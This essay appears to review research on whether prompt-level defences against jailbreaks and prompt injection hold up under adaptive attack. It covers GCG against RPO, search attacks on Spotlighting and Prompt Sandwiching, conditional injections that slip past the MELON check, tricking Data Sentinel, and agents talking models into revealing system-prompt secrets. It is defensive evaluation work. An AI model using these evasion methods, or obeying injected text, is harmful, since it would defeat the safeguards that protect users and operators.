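On Vicuna, by contrast, GCG had a baseline success rate of 58%, so the adaptive test could have detected a failure of RPO. It found one success in 100, and the interval for that count has an upper limit of 5.4%. Unless something went wrong with the attack, RPO stopped this particular search.

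RPO didn't make Vicuna robust, though. Adaptive PAIR succeeded 20% of the time, and a role-play template from a public website succeeded 70% of the time, down from 79% without RPO. That template was one of the three attacks in RPO's training loop, although the training ran on Llama-2. Because an attacker can copy the template instead of running GCG, the 1% result for GCG in this test is very little evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's lack of safety training made it less responsive to the suffix.

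### Who decides what counts as a success?

Xiong and colleagues calculated their 92% by keyword matching, and they state the rule backwards in their appendix. As printed, a reply counts as a jailbreak if it contains a phrase from a list, but the list for AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP consists largely of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" and "I can't assist". If they applied the same printed rule to GCG, 92% would mean that Llama-2 refused 92 of 100 requests, and most of the conflict with Zhou and colleagues' result would disappear.

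Their results on Mistral rule this out. The DPP patch for that model, which tells it to apologise in certain cases, cut the measured success rates for AutoDAN and GCG from 97% or more to 3% or less. Under the printed rule, more apologies would have raised those rates. The printed rule would also mean that unprotected Mistral refused every PAIR and TAP prompt, which is hard to believe of a model with weak refusal training. The code almost certainly counted replies without any of the phrases as successes, so the mistake is in the appendix, not the results.

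*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) states the rule correctly: a reply counts as a success only if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases and is at least ten characters long. This check is free to run and always gives the same answer, but it makes errors in both directions. Xiong and colleagues' list includes "never", "illegal" and "is not", which could easily appear in a long, harmful answer. An off-topic reply, meanwhile, counts as a success if it contains no listed phrase.

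Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters by scoring attacks with three judges. GCG's success rate on unprotected Llama-2 was 34% by keyword matching, 4% by a fine-tuned classifier, and 18% by a language model that graded replies against a written rubric. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching and 2.7% by the rubric, averaged over three models. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies they read, the model had translated the request back into English instead of answering it.

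A gap between 34% and 4% on the same model makes the baselines of 55% and 2% seem less surprising. The judge may account for much of that difference, although Nguyen and colleagues used a different classifier from Zhou and colleagues.

Classifiers have their own weaknesses. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that moderation models, such as Llama Guard, look for harmful content, which is not quite the same as checking whether a harmful request was fulfilled. A dangerous answer in neutral language may pass as safe. Mu compared six judges designed for jailbreaks with human labels. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of replies in one dataset. The JailbreakBench judge, run on a different underlying model from the original, was 85.5% accurate on a harder dataset that left out refusals, but human labellers rejected more than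 a third of the replies it counted as successes.

An inaccurate judge can still produce a roughly correct overall rate. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge made about 30 false alarms and missed about 18 real successes among 330 replies. It would therefore have reported a success rate of 26%, when the human labels gave 22%. In general, if a judge catches a share t of real successes and wrongly passes a share f of failures, a true rate of p produces a measured rate of

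t × p + f × (1 − p)

When p is close to zero, there are almost no real successes to miss, so missed successes can't offset false alarms. The judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) are an extreme case. The benchmark's designers tuned them to catch hazardous replies and accepted many false alarms as a result, with t = 83.6% and f = 37.9%. With these values, the measured rate would average 38% even if no attack worked, and 84% if every attack did.

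So a judge with fixed error rates, even a poor one, makes the measured rates differ less than the true ones. It would not turn a true rate near zero into 92%. To do that, a judge would have to misjudge one kind of reply nearly every time, as keyword matching did with the translated requests. If adaptive GCG made Llama-2 produce a lot of text that was neither a refusal nor an answer, the 92% could be badly inflated.

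Human labelling is the usual standard, but it is slow and annotators don't always agree. In one of Mu's datasets, three annotators labelled each reply, with an agreement score of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand because they don't trust automatic judges when an attacker is optimising. Checking by hand removes false successes but can't recover real ones that the automatic score missed, so on this count their reported success rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

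Their reinforcement learning attack particularly needed the check. Its reward came partly from a classifier, and it allowed five attempts in each of 32 sessions, or 160 attempts per request. Suppose that a judge wrongly passes just 2% of failed replies, and that these errors are independent. The probability of at least one false success in 160 attempts is then

1 − 0.98¹⁶⁰ ≈ 96%

An evaluator who reported the best attempt without reading it could get a rate of 96% for an attack that never worked.

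Repeated attempts also produce real successes. Nguyen and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama-2 with no jailbreak. The rubric judge found no successes when the model answered each request once, but found at least one success for half of the requests when the model answered each one 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting. Allowing 160 attempts is fair, because an attacker is free to make that many. But a success rate from 160 attempts against a defended model needs to be compared with the rate from 160 attempts without the defence, and Nasr and colleagues give no such baseline for RPO.

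### The same attack in name only

Two teams can run GCG for the same number of steps and still run quite different attacks, because its success depends heavily on which compliant phrase it optimises for. Zhu, Amos and colleagues found that replacing the default phrases with ones chosen for the model raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 14% to 80%, and this did not require changing the search. Small differences in how each team formatted the conversation might also matter, though nobody has isolated their effect on RPO.

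The choice of requests and judge can change a result a lot, even within one paper. On GPT-4, Zhou and colleagues found that RPO cut PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6% on JailbreakBench, but only from 33.8% to 31.2% on HarmBench. They attribute the weaker results on HarmBench to its wider range of requests, which includes copyright infringement and other categories that RPO's training didn't cover.

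The teams may not have tested the same suffix. Xiong and colleagues downloaded two suffixes that the RPO team had released, one for Llama-2 and one for Starling-7B. The abstract of an early version of the RPO paper reports a result on Starling-7B, but the later paper doesn't use that model. The released Llama-2 suffix might therefore be older than the one that scored 0%.

On Starling-7B, Xiong and colleagues found that RPO gave far less protection. Transferred GCG succeeded 78% of the time with RPO and 100% without it, while AutoDAN succeeded 98% of the time with RPO and 99% without it. These attacks didn't adapt to the suffix, so adaptation isn't the only reason outside tests of RPO look worse than its designers' tests. The 20 jailbreaks in the early paper may have been easier to stop.

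### Could the suffix have helped the attacker?

Strangely, Xiong and colleagues' 92% is about six and a half standard errors higher than the 55% they measured without any defence. This is consistent with the theory, because the undefended baseline is not an upper limit for adaptive attacks. If a patch happens to make a few attack texts more effective, a search will tend to find them.

A bug could explain the difference. If the program had let GCG overwrite the defensive suffix as well as its own tokens, the attacker would have had a longer string to optimise. But a general bug should also have raised the adaptive rates against other defences, and the same procedure gave rates of only 12% against DPP, 19% against Goal Prioritization and 21% against Self-Reminder.

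The keyword judge is a more likely explanation. Adaptive GCG and RPO together add two near-gibberish strings to the input, and Llama-2 might respond with gibberish, which the judge would count as a success. Obidov and colleagues' finding that RPO reduced Vicuna to guessing on a multiple-choice exam makes this more plausible. But RPO hardly changed Llama-2's win rate on ordinary questions (79.2%, compared with 81.4% without it), and transferred GCG attacks scored only 19% with the same judge. The RPO suffix doesn't make the model produce gibberish by itself, so it would have to do so in combination with an attack string optimised to work with it.

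It's also possible that the suffix itself makes Llama-2 easier to attack. RPO's training rewarded refusals on the attacks used in training, but didn't constrain the suffix's effect when combined with other strings. The resulting suffix is very unusual text. Xiong and colleagues measured its perplexity, a score for how poorly a language model predicts a text, at 8,781, compared with 57 for DPP. Refusal training probably included few inputs like this, so the model may be easy to push towards either refusing or complying when it receives one. GCG could then find tokens that, when followed by the defender's suffix, make the model comply.

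The results for the other attacks fit this idea. Adaptive AutoDAN and ICA, which use readable text, succeeded 17% and 36% of the time against RPO, down from baselines of 64% and 69%. If RPO had weakened Llama-2's refusals in general, those attacks should have succeeded more often too. The effect seems specific to token-level search, which is consistent with either a vulnerable suffix or garbled replies. Rescoring the saved replies with a better judge would distinguish between these two explanations. Running GCG with 20 random tokens in place of RPO would show whether RPO's particular tokens matter.

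### Which model did Nasr and colleagues attack?

Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand, so their results could help explain the difference, but they don't name the model that RPO was protecting. They mention a closed model without safety training, but from the context this seems to be the model that wrote the attacks. They say they followed the original evaluation on HarmBench, where Zhou and colleagues used Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and two GPT models. GCG requires gradients, so the target was most likely one of the two open models, Vicuna-13B or Llama-2-7B.

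If Nasr and colleagues tested Llama-2, their 96% supports Xiong and colleagues' 92% and makes it unlikely that garbled replies account for most of that figure. If they tested Vicuna, their result conflicts with the 1% that Zhou and colleagues reported for the same kind of attack, although on different requests. Either way, 96% is far above the 31.9% and 65.6% that Zhou and colleagues measured for GCG on the unprotected models with HarmBench. Nasr and colleagues may have run GCG better, which would also have raised their undefended rate. Their test is strong evidence that RPO can fail almost completely, but without the undefended rate it doesn't show whether the suffix gave a little protection, gave none, or made things worse.

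## Does the gap persist with stronger attackers and newer models?

Nasr and colleagues ran the same search for prompt injections with and without each prompt-level defence. On three of the four models, the search succeeded at least 95% of the time with or without the defence. Tests from 2026 also show a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, although some defences remain partly effective. For the newest frontier models, most published adaptive results cover the model alone or a whole product, so it's harder to tell what a prompt-level defence contributes.

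### Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching under search

In an October 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They chose the attacks they expected to work best against each defence, using search-based attacks and human attackers against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

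The search ran on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads planted instructions while doing simulated office tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the candidate injections, with up to 800 queries per case. The fixed attack was AgentDojo's template, which presents the injection as an important instruction.

| Model | Patch | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
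| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Prompt Sandwiching | 25% | 100% | 17 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Prompt Sandwiching | 4% | 99% | 37 |
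| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |

Nasr and colleagues summarise these results as a rise from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3 trained to resist injections. Even with no patch, the fixed attack succeeded against this model only 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate by just two points. So the patches did little on that model even against an old attack, and most of the jump on MetaSecAlign reflects the model's training.

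The patches look even weaker when compared with the undefended search. On the first three models, the adaptive attack's success rate was within a few points of that baseline. The patches didn't slow the attacker much either. On Gemini, a typical successful search needed 14 queries instead of 13.

GPT-5 Mini is an exception. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a fall of nearly four standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences "offer no robustness improvement beyond the undefended model", which is too strong for this result. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test it. They may well be right, since they ran the search only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs.

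The version of Spotlighting they used also matters. They describe it as marking text with delimiters, which sounds like the variant that Hines and colleagues themselves advise against. Datamarking or encoding might have done better.

### What the contest adds

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes that covered agents built on ten models. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed, but the appendix gives success rates per submission for the same task with and without the patch.

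With Spotlighting, the rate rose in four of the six model settings. It went from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, but fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. Prompt Sandwiching also had mixed results, with a fall from 14.3% to 7.8% on Grok 4 and a rise from 5.3% to 12.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on. Each pair is weak evidence on its own, because each patch faced only one task and people kept shortening attacks that already worked. Together, the pairs show no consistent protection.

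Nasr and colleagues could compare people directly with the search on 29 combinations of model, defence and task. At least one person succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. Much of that advantage came from the number of people, since hundreds worked on a typical case and the search had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search, so a skilled individual was roughly as good as the search. Even so, the contest shows that people can find attacks that the search misses. For instance, a few people got past Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, though fewer than 1% of submissions worked.

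### Defences that change more than the prompt

The other defences did little better, so the problem isn't confined to patches. Reinforcement-learning attacks broke two trained models, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, in every case tested. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four detectors. It succeeded 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard, but with that detector the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. The patches, by contrast, left utility roughly unchanged on most models, although Spotlighting cut it from 57% to 39% on Llama-3.3.

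Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had reached a similar conclusion earlier that year with older models and an attacker who had more access, able to read the weights and knowing the defence in detail. The eight defences they tested on 100 cases included an instruction to ignore outside commands, delimiters around the untrusted text, and a repeat of the user's request. Using GCG and related methods, they got past each defence more than half the time on every agent they tested it with. One agent was built on Vicuna-7B and the other on Llama3-8B.

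Plain injections succeeded 56% of the time on the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. As with DefensiveTokens, part of the gap between those rates and the adaptive attacks' rates comes from using a stronger attack. Zhan and colleagues isolate the effect of adaptation for paraphrasing, a prompt-level defence in which a model rewords the untrusted text before the agent reads it. Strings optimised without the paraphraser succeeded 53% of the time on Vicuna and 8% on Llama. Strings optimised with it in place succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 54% on Llama, so adaptation accounted for 46 percentage points on Llama.

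### Learning from replies or simply trying again

An adaptive attacker usually gets many attempts, while a fixed test often allows one. Some of the gap could come from repetition alone. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a patch cuts the chance that each attempt succeeds from 20% to 10%. A test with one attempt per request would show that the patch halves the risk. After ten attempts, the attacker succeeds 89% of the time without the patch and 65% with it, so the patch removes only about a quarter of the successes. After 50 attempts, the attacker succeeds more than 99% of the time either way. The benefit shrinks even though the patch works equally well on every attempt and the attacker learns nothing between attempts.

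*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, from November 2026, measured the effect of repeated attempts. A small Mistral model wrote jailbreaks for 300 harmful requests, with up to ten attempts at each. The layered defence in the table combines delimiters and a safety reminder, then has the model review its own reply in a fresh context. That review step makes it a small system rather than a patch. The two right-hand columns give the share of undefended successes that each defence removed.

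| Model | Defence | One fixed prompt | Up to ten attempts | Removed, fixed | Removed, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 34.0% | 74.3% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 31% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 40% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 71% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 21.7% | 47.7% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-Reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 63% | 66% |
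| Llama-3.1-8B | Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 68% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 82% | 75% |

Attack success rates rose by 8 to 40 points, but the largest rise was on a model with no defence. The share of successful attacks that a patch removes is a better measure of the patch. By that measure, Self-Reminder on Llama lost none of its effect and Spotlighting on the same model lost half, although the two had been within a point of each other on the fixed test. The paper suggests that an attacker can more easily persuade a model to stop treating text as data than to abandon a safety obligation. Spotlighting was also at a disadvantage because its designers meant it for untrusted documents, and this test wrapped the user's whole message in delimiters.

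To test whether the attacker benefited from seeing Qwen's replies or only from repeated tries, the researchers reran the attack on 100 of the requests with the replies hidden. The attacker's only feedback was that its earlier attempts had failed.

| Defence on Qwen | One fixed prompt | Ten attempts, replies hidden | Ten attempts, replies visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 70 | 72 |
| Layered | 11 | 41 | 48 |

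Most of the extra successes came from having more attempts. Without a defence, 37 of the 39 remained when the attacker couldn't see the replies, and with the layered defence, 30 of the 37 did. The differences of two and seven are small enough to be chance. Even without seeing replies, the attacker wrote a new prompt for each of its ten attempts. The researchers didn't run this control on either patch alone. A small attacking model may also be poor at using the replies, so a more capable one could gain more from them.

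At 9.7% per attempt, the formula for independent attempts predicts that ten attempts would beat the layered defence 64% of the time, but the observed rate was 45.0%. This is probably because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. If half of them had a 20% chance of success on each attempt and the other half had none, the average for one attempt would be 10% and the rate after ten would be about 45%. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether a defence is slightly weak against all requests or very weak against some.

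### Two injection studies from 2026

In June 2026, He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven injection defences for Qwen3-4B. For each defence they took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive one. Averaged over the seven, the success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. Their detailed results show that the two patches contributed very little to that rise:

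| Defence | Best fixed attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| Mean of four detectors and one trained model | 16.2% | 42.5% |

Spotlighting had a small gap because it barely worked even against fixed attacks. Prompt Sandwiching is more interesting because it roughly halved the number of successful attacks in both tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best adaptive attack also did no better against Prompt Sandwiching than the best fixed attack, as both succeeded 10% of the time.

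The adaptive attacks ran on only 40 cases, compared with 420 for the fixed ones, so the 27.5% success rate against Prompt Sandwiching represents 11 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 44%. He and colleagues chose those 40 cases because older injections already worked on them without a defence. Even so, their best search succeeded on only 57.5% of them with no defence in place, so it missed attacks that existed. The search used a four-billion-parameter model to write the injections and had 200 queries per case. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 800 queries, Nasr and colleagues got past Prompt Sandwiching at least 95% of the time on three larger models.

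*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, measured how long defences lasted. The researchers put three secrets in the instructions of a Gemini 2.5 Pro chatbot and had a second copy of the model try to extract them, with ten attacks per round. They tested nine configurations, including one with no defence. That one gave up everything by round 9. The times at which the four patches leaked all three secrets varied widely:

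- Security rules in the prompt lasted 49 rounds.
- Delimiters lasted 84.
- A stated ranking of the developer's instructions above the user's lasted 247.
- Security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted 277.

A program that screened the input lasted 39. The exact order is uncertain because each figure comes from one campaign, but the patches clearly delayed the attacker. Against the longest-lasting patch, the attacker needed about 2,770 attempts instead of 90. That patch had looked nearly perfect in a 25-round test, with a leak rate of 0.4% and no secrets lost.

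The paper concludes that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. This is true of the defences used individually. But when the researchers combined every defence except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted fragments of the instructions, and none extracted a secret. The combination might have failed later, but it held for all 500 rounds.

The only defence that held was the output filter, ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the secret instructions. It let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks, including runs that combined it with other defences. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring program also searched for exact text, so both programs would have missed a secret that the model encoded or spelled out letter by letter. The paper acknowledges this weakness. Its main sponsor, Swept AI, sells this kind of testing. Still, persuasion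 doesn't work on a text-matching program, so an attacker has to find a gap in its rule.

Other tests of enforcement outside the model gave similar results. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), adaptive attacks modestly weakened the text defence and sometimes changed the task, such as by getting the model to write a haiku. None of them authorised an action, because code outside the model controlled permissions. The developers of Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. These results are for whole systems, so they don't support the claim that a patch alone would hold.

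### Current frontier models

Newer models resist old attacks far better, but the gap persists. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that revised their prompts. In an earlier version, *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest tree search broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests, much lower than the rates for the open models of 2023 and 2024. Both versions tested the models without an added patch.

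The strongest recent evidence on prompt injection comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026). They note that injections from a public contest run by the security firm Gray Swan now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then built a more capable attacker that uses teams of AI agents to search for attacks in parallel. Each team starts with a different strategy, and the agents share notes and their best attempts. When a search succeeds, the program can add the strategy to a database for later searches.

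This attacker still found working injections against the most robust models tested, including versions of Gemini, and all the models became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. A low success rate for adaptive attacks measured with last year's attacker may therefore rise with a stronger one, even if the defended model stays the same.

However, the contest figures and the swarm's successes aren't directly comparable. Kurakin and colleagues asked the attacker to trigger a random, harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. A model that avoids harmful actions might resist a malicious injection but still make one of these harmless calls. They also turned off Gemini's protections outside the model, so the results apply to neither a patch nor the finished product.

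Developers now publish some figures for repeated attacks on their own products. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 gives a success rate of 17.8% for a single injection attempt against an agent that operates a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had succeeded independently at the 17.8% rate, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, so the setting mattered more than the safeguards.

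Attacks succeed much less often against later models. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own browser software succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. On a general injection test by Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser figure is for a whole product, so the model's training and other safeguards may both have contributed to it.

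Developers still patch these models through the system prompt. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt than with no system prompt, and it found the same for Mythos 5.1. These results show that added text can still help a current model, but an attacker searching for a way past the instructions could get a different result. With Mythos 5, Anthropic changed the system prompt to deal with most of the problems it had found in some areas of child safety, and said it was working to address them in training for future models.

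## Must a defence hold against an attacker who knows it?

Tests have given attackers different amounts of information. Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker access to the model's weights and the defence, while participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest didn't know that a defence might be running. A developer who keeps a defence on a private server may reasonably ask why it has to hold against an attacker who has read it.

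### The enemy knows the system

The usual answer in security goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. His second rule was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures its design, so that only the key has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". One reason for the rule is that an army can replace a lost key faster than it can invent and distribute a new design.

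Nasr and colleagues apply the same rule to language models. They assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, because they want to measure the strength of the defence rather than the limits of one attacker. They would accept a defence that, like good encryption, takes more computing power to break than anyone has, but not one that a cluster of GPUs could break in a day.

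A developer who calls a patch robust is claiming that it holds against every text an attacker could send. One working attack refutes that claim, whatever the attacker knew when they found it. Keeping the patch secret makes working attacks harder to find but doesn't make them fail, so an evaluator who wants to know whether they exist should use all the information available.

### The case for hiding the patch

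Mo and colleagues, who trained the PAT prefix, think this standard is too demanding for chatbots. They treat robustness against fully informed attackers as an ideal, and argue that developers should aim to resist attackers who can't see the model's weights or the key parts of the defence. They point out that the defender is usually the model's developer, who can monitor inputs and outputs.

This argument is stronger than it may look. Kerckhoffs was writing about telegraph traffic, where an enemy could work on an intercepted message for weeks unnoticed. An attacker can't compute gradients without seeing a chatbot's weights, or practise on an exact copy without seeing the patch. Every attempt has to go through the developer's servers, where software can count and flag it and close the account. A patch is also easy to change, so a developer could train a new one every week and treat it like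 a key. Even Kerckhoffs asked only that a cipher be unbreakable in practice. And if no patch can pass a test with full knowledge, a strict pass mark would rule out even those that block most of the attacks a service receives.

In its July 2026 report on Opus 5, Anthropic describes testing under a "deliberately permissive threat model" in which the attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. This is a harder test than most real attacks, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment and risk detection every time they try.

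PAT is a poor example of a secret defence. Mo and colleagues published their code, and they suggest that a developer could generate one prefix to protect several models. A shared prefix has more chances to leak and takes longer to replace. Their main test also gave attackers the weights of the open models, because GCG can't run without them. It therefore measured the effect of hiding the prefix alone, not the prefix and the weights together.

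### Can a patch stay secret?

A defence written in the prompt is part of the text the model reads, so the model can repeat it to a user. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested how often this happens. They put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of each text model on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies, and instructed the model never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to talk the model into revealing the code.

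The agent obtained the code from 296 of 363 models. Serpa and colleagues discarded 17 of the others and had not finished testing the remaining 50, so they don't claim that any model is secure. They counted only exact matches, so the judge had little room for error. The catalogue includes many cheap and specialised models, so the overall rate may not apply to the best ones. An attacker needs to steal a patch only once, so a single leak matters even if the model doesn't leak every time.

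A developer who tells a model to keep its defence secret is relying on a second prompt-level defence to protect the first. The instruction to protect the code was a defence of this kind, and it failed on four in five models.

Serpa and colleagues also point to public collections of leaked system prompts from Cursor, Replit and more than 30 other AI products. OWASP, which publishes security guidance, advises that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that developers should not use it as a security control.

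Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Just Ask* that their agent recovered the hidden prompts of all 41 commercial models it tried, with at most 20 attempts per model. This result is weaker than it sounds because they usually had no true prompt to compare with, so they counted a success when repeated attempts produced similar text. A model that produced the same plausible but invented prompt each time would also count as a success. About a quarter of the models named the wrong developer, which suggests that some of the recovered text came from training data. But for one part of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, they could compare the recovered text with text taken from the installed software, and the two were very close in meaning.

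They also ran a controlled test on four frontier models with known prompts. Telling the models not to reveal their instructions made the recovered text only 6.0% less accurate, while describing the likely attacks in the prompt made it 18.4% less accurate.

How much a leak helps depends on the attack. A rough paraphrase of the patch is enough for a person or for a language model that writes jailbreaks. GCG needs the exact tokens, so a paraphrase of an unreadable string such as RPO's would not help. But in Serpa and colleagues' test, the models exactly repeated codes made of random characters, so an unreadable patch could leak too. The embeddings in DefensiveTokens should be much harder to steal through conversation, because no text corresponds to them.

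### What secrecy was worth to MELON

Even a patch that never leaks gives limited protection, because searches such as PAIR and TAP can adapt to it from the model's replies alone. MELON, a prompt-injection defence that relies on a hidden check, provides the most direct measurement of what secrecy adds. MELON runs the agent twice. It records every tool call in a normal first run, then replaces the user's request with a harmless instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent repeats a tool call from the first run, the call probably came from the tool output and not from the user, so MELON flags an injection. An attacker therefore needs text that hijacks the agent in the first run but not in the second.

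Nasr and colleagues first ran their search against MELON on Llama-3.3 70B without giving the attacking model any information about the defence, and the attack succeeded 76% of the time. Some of the injections happened to trigger the malicious call only when the agent had the user's real request. When the attacking model was then given full information about MELON's paper and implementation, it quickly learned to write conditional injections that an agent would ignore if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

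Without a defence, the same search had succeeded every time on this model. So MELON stopped about 24% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about it and 5% of attacks by one who did. Secrecy provided roughly four-fifths of MELON's protection, which supports the case for hiding a defence, though MELON gave little protection even when the attacker didn't know about it.

MELON's method is also public, so a company can hide only the fact that it uses MELON. An attacker could add the condition to every injection in case the target uses it, with almost no downside.

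Data Sentinel, another defence they attacked, uses something closer to a real key. A detector model receives a secret string and has to repeat it while ignoring the untrusted text. If it fails, the defence treats the text as an injection. The reinforcement learning attacker found wording that redefined the user's task so mildly that the detector could still repeat the string, so the attacker didn't have to guess it. The protected model then did the attacker's task about as well as an undefended one. The attacker had some unusual help, because its score included how likely the detector was to repeat the string.

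The model's reply often shows whether an attempt to get past a patch came close, and the attacker can build on it, whereas an almost correct guess at a good cipher's key looks no different from a completely wrong one. Replacing the patch every week would help only if old attacks failed against the new patch and new ones took a long time to find, but a typical successful search against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 14 queries.

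### What is the developer claiming?

The right test depends on what the developer says the patch does. If the developer makes the modest claim that it stops casual attacks, such as jailbreaks copied from a website, a fixed list of attacks is a suitable test, as long as the attacks are in current use and work on the same model without the patch. DPP's and PAT's low attack success rates against old attacks support this claim for some models from 2023. Anthropic's finding that safety instructions helped Mythos 5.1 handle harmful requests is similar evidence for a current model. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors, at least, have some value against unsophisticated attackers.

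This claim can go out of date quickly, because casual attackers copy skilled ones. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack optimised on one harmful question also worked on questions not used in the search. One person could therefore run the search and share the result with many others.

A developer might instead claim that the patch makes attacks take more effort. To support this, an evaluator needs to report success rates at several search budgets, with and without the patch. Spotlighting added almost no effort to a search on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the most durable patch in the experiment with three hidden secrets raised the number of attempts needed about 30-fold. That increase is a lot of work for someone typing by hand but very little for a script. The evaluator should also measure the effort for an attacker who has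 read the patch, because the first attacker may have to work hard to figure out a defence, but later ones can read about it.

The most ambitious claim is that the patch withstands a determined attacker, and Kerckhoffs's rule applies to it in full. Testing it requires skilled people and strong search methods, given full details of the patch and a large budget. None of the prompt-level defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked would meet this standard. Developers most need a patch this strong when a single successful attack could do serious harm, for example if an agent can move money.

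### Query limits, monitoring and bans

A weak patch can be more useful in a service that watches for attacks. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability q. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose a patch cuts the chance that each attack attempt succeeds from 20% to 2%. Without monitoring, a persistent attacker eventually succeeds either way. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the account blocked, the patch cuts the attacker's overall chance of success from 71% to 17%. But an attacker who can open ten accounts still gets through 84% of the time, so the patch's benefit depends on how hard it is to get a new account.

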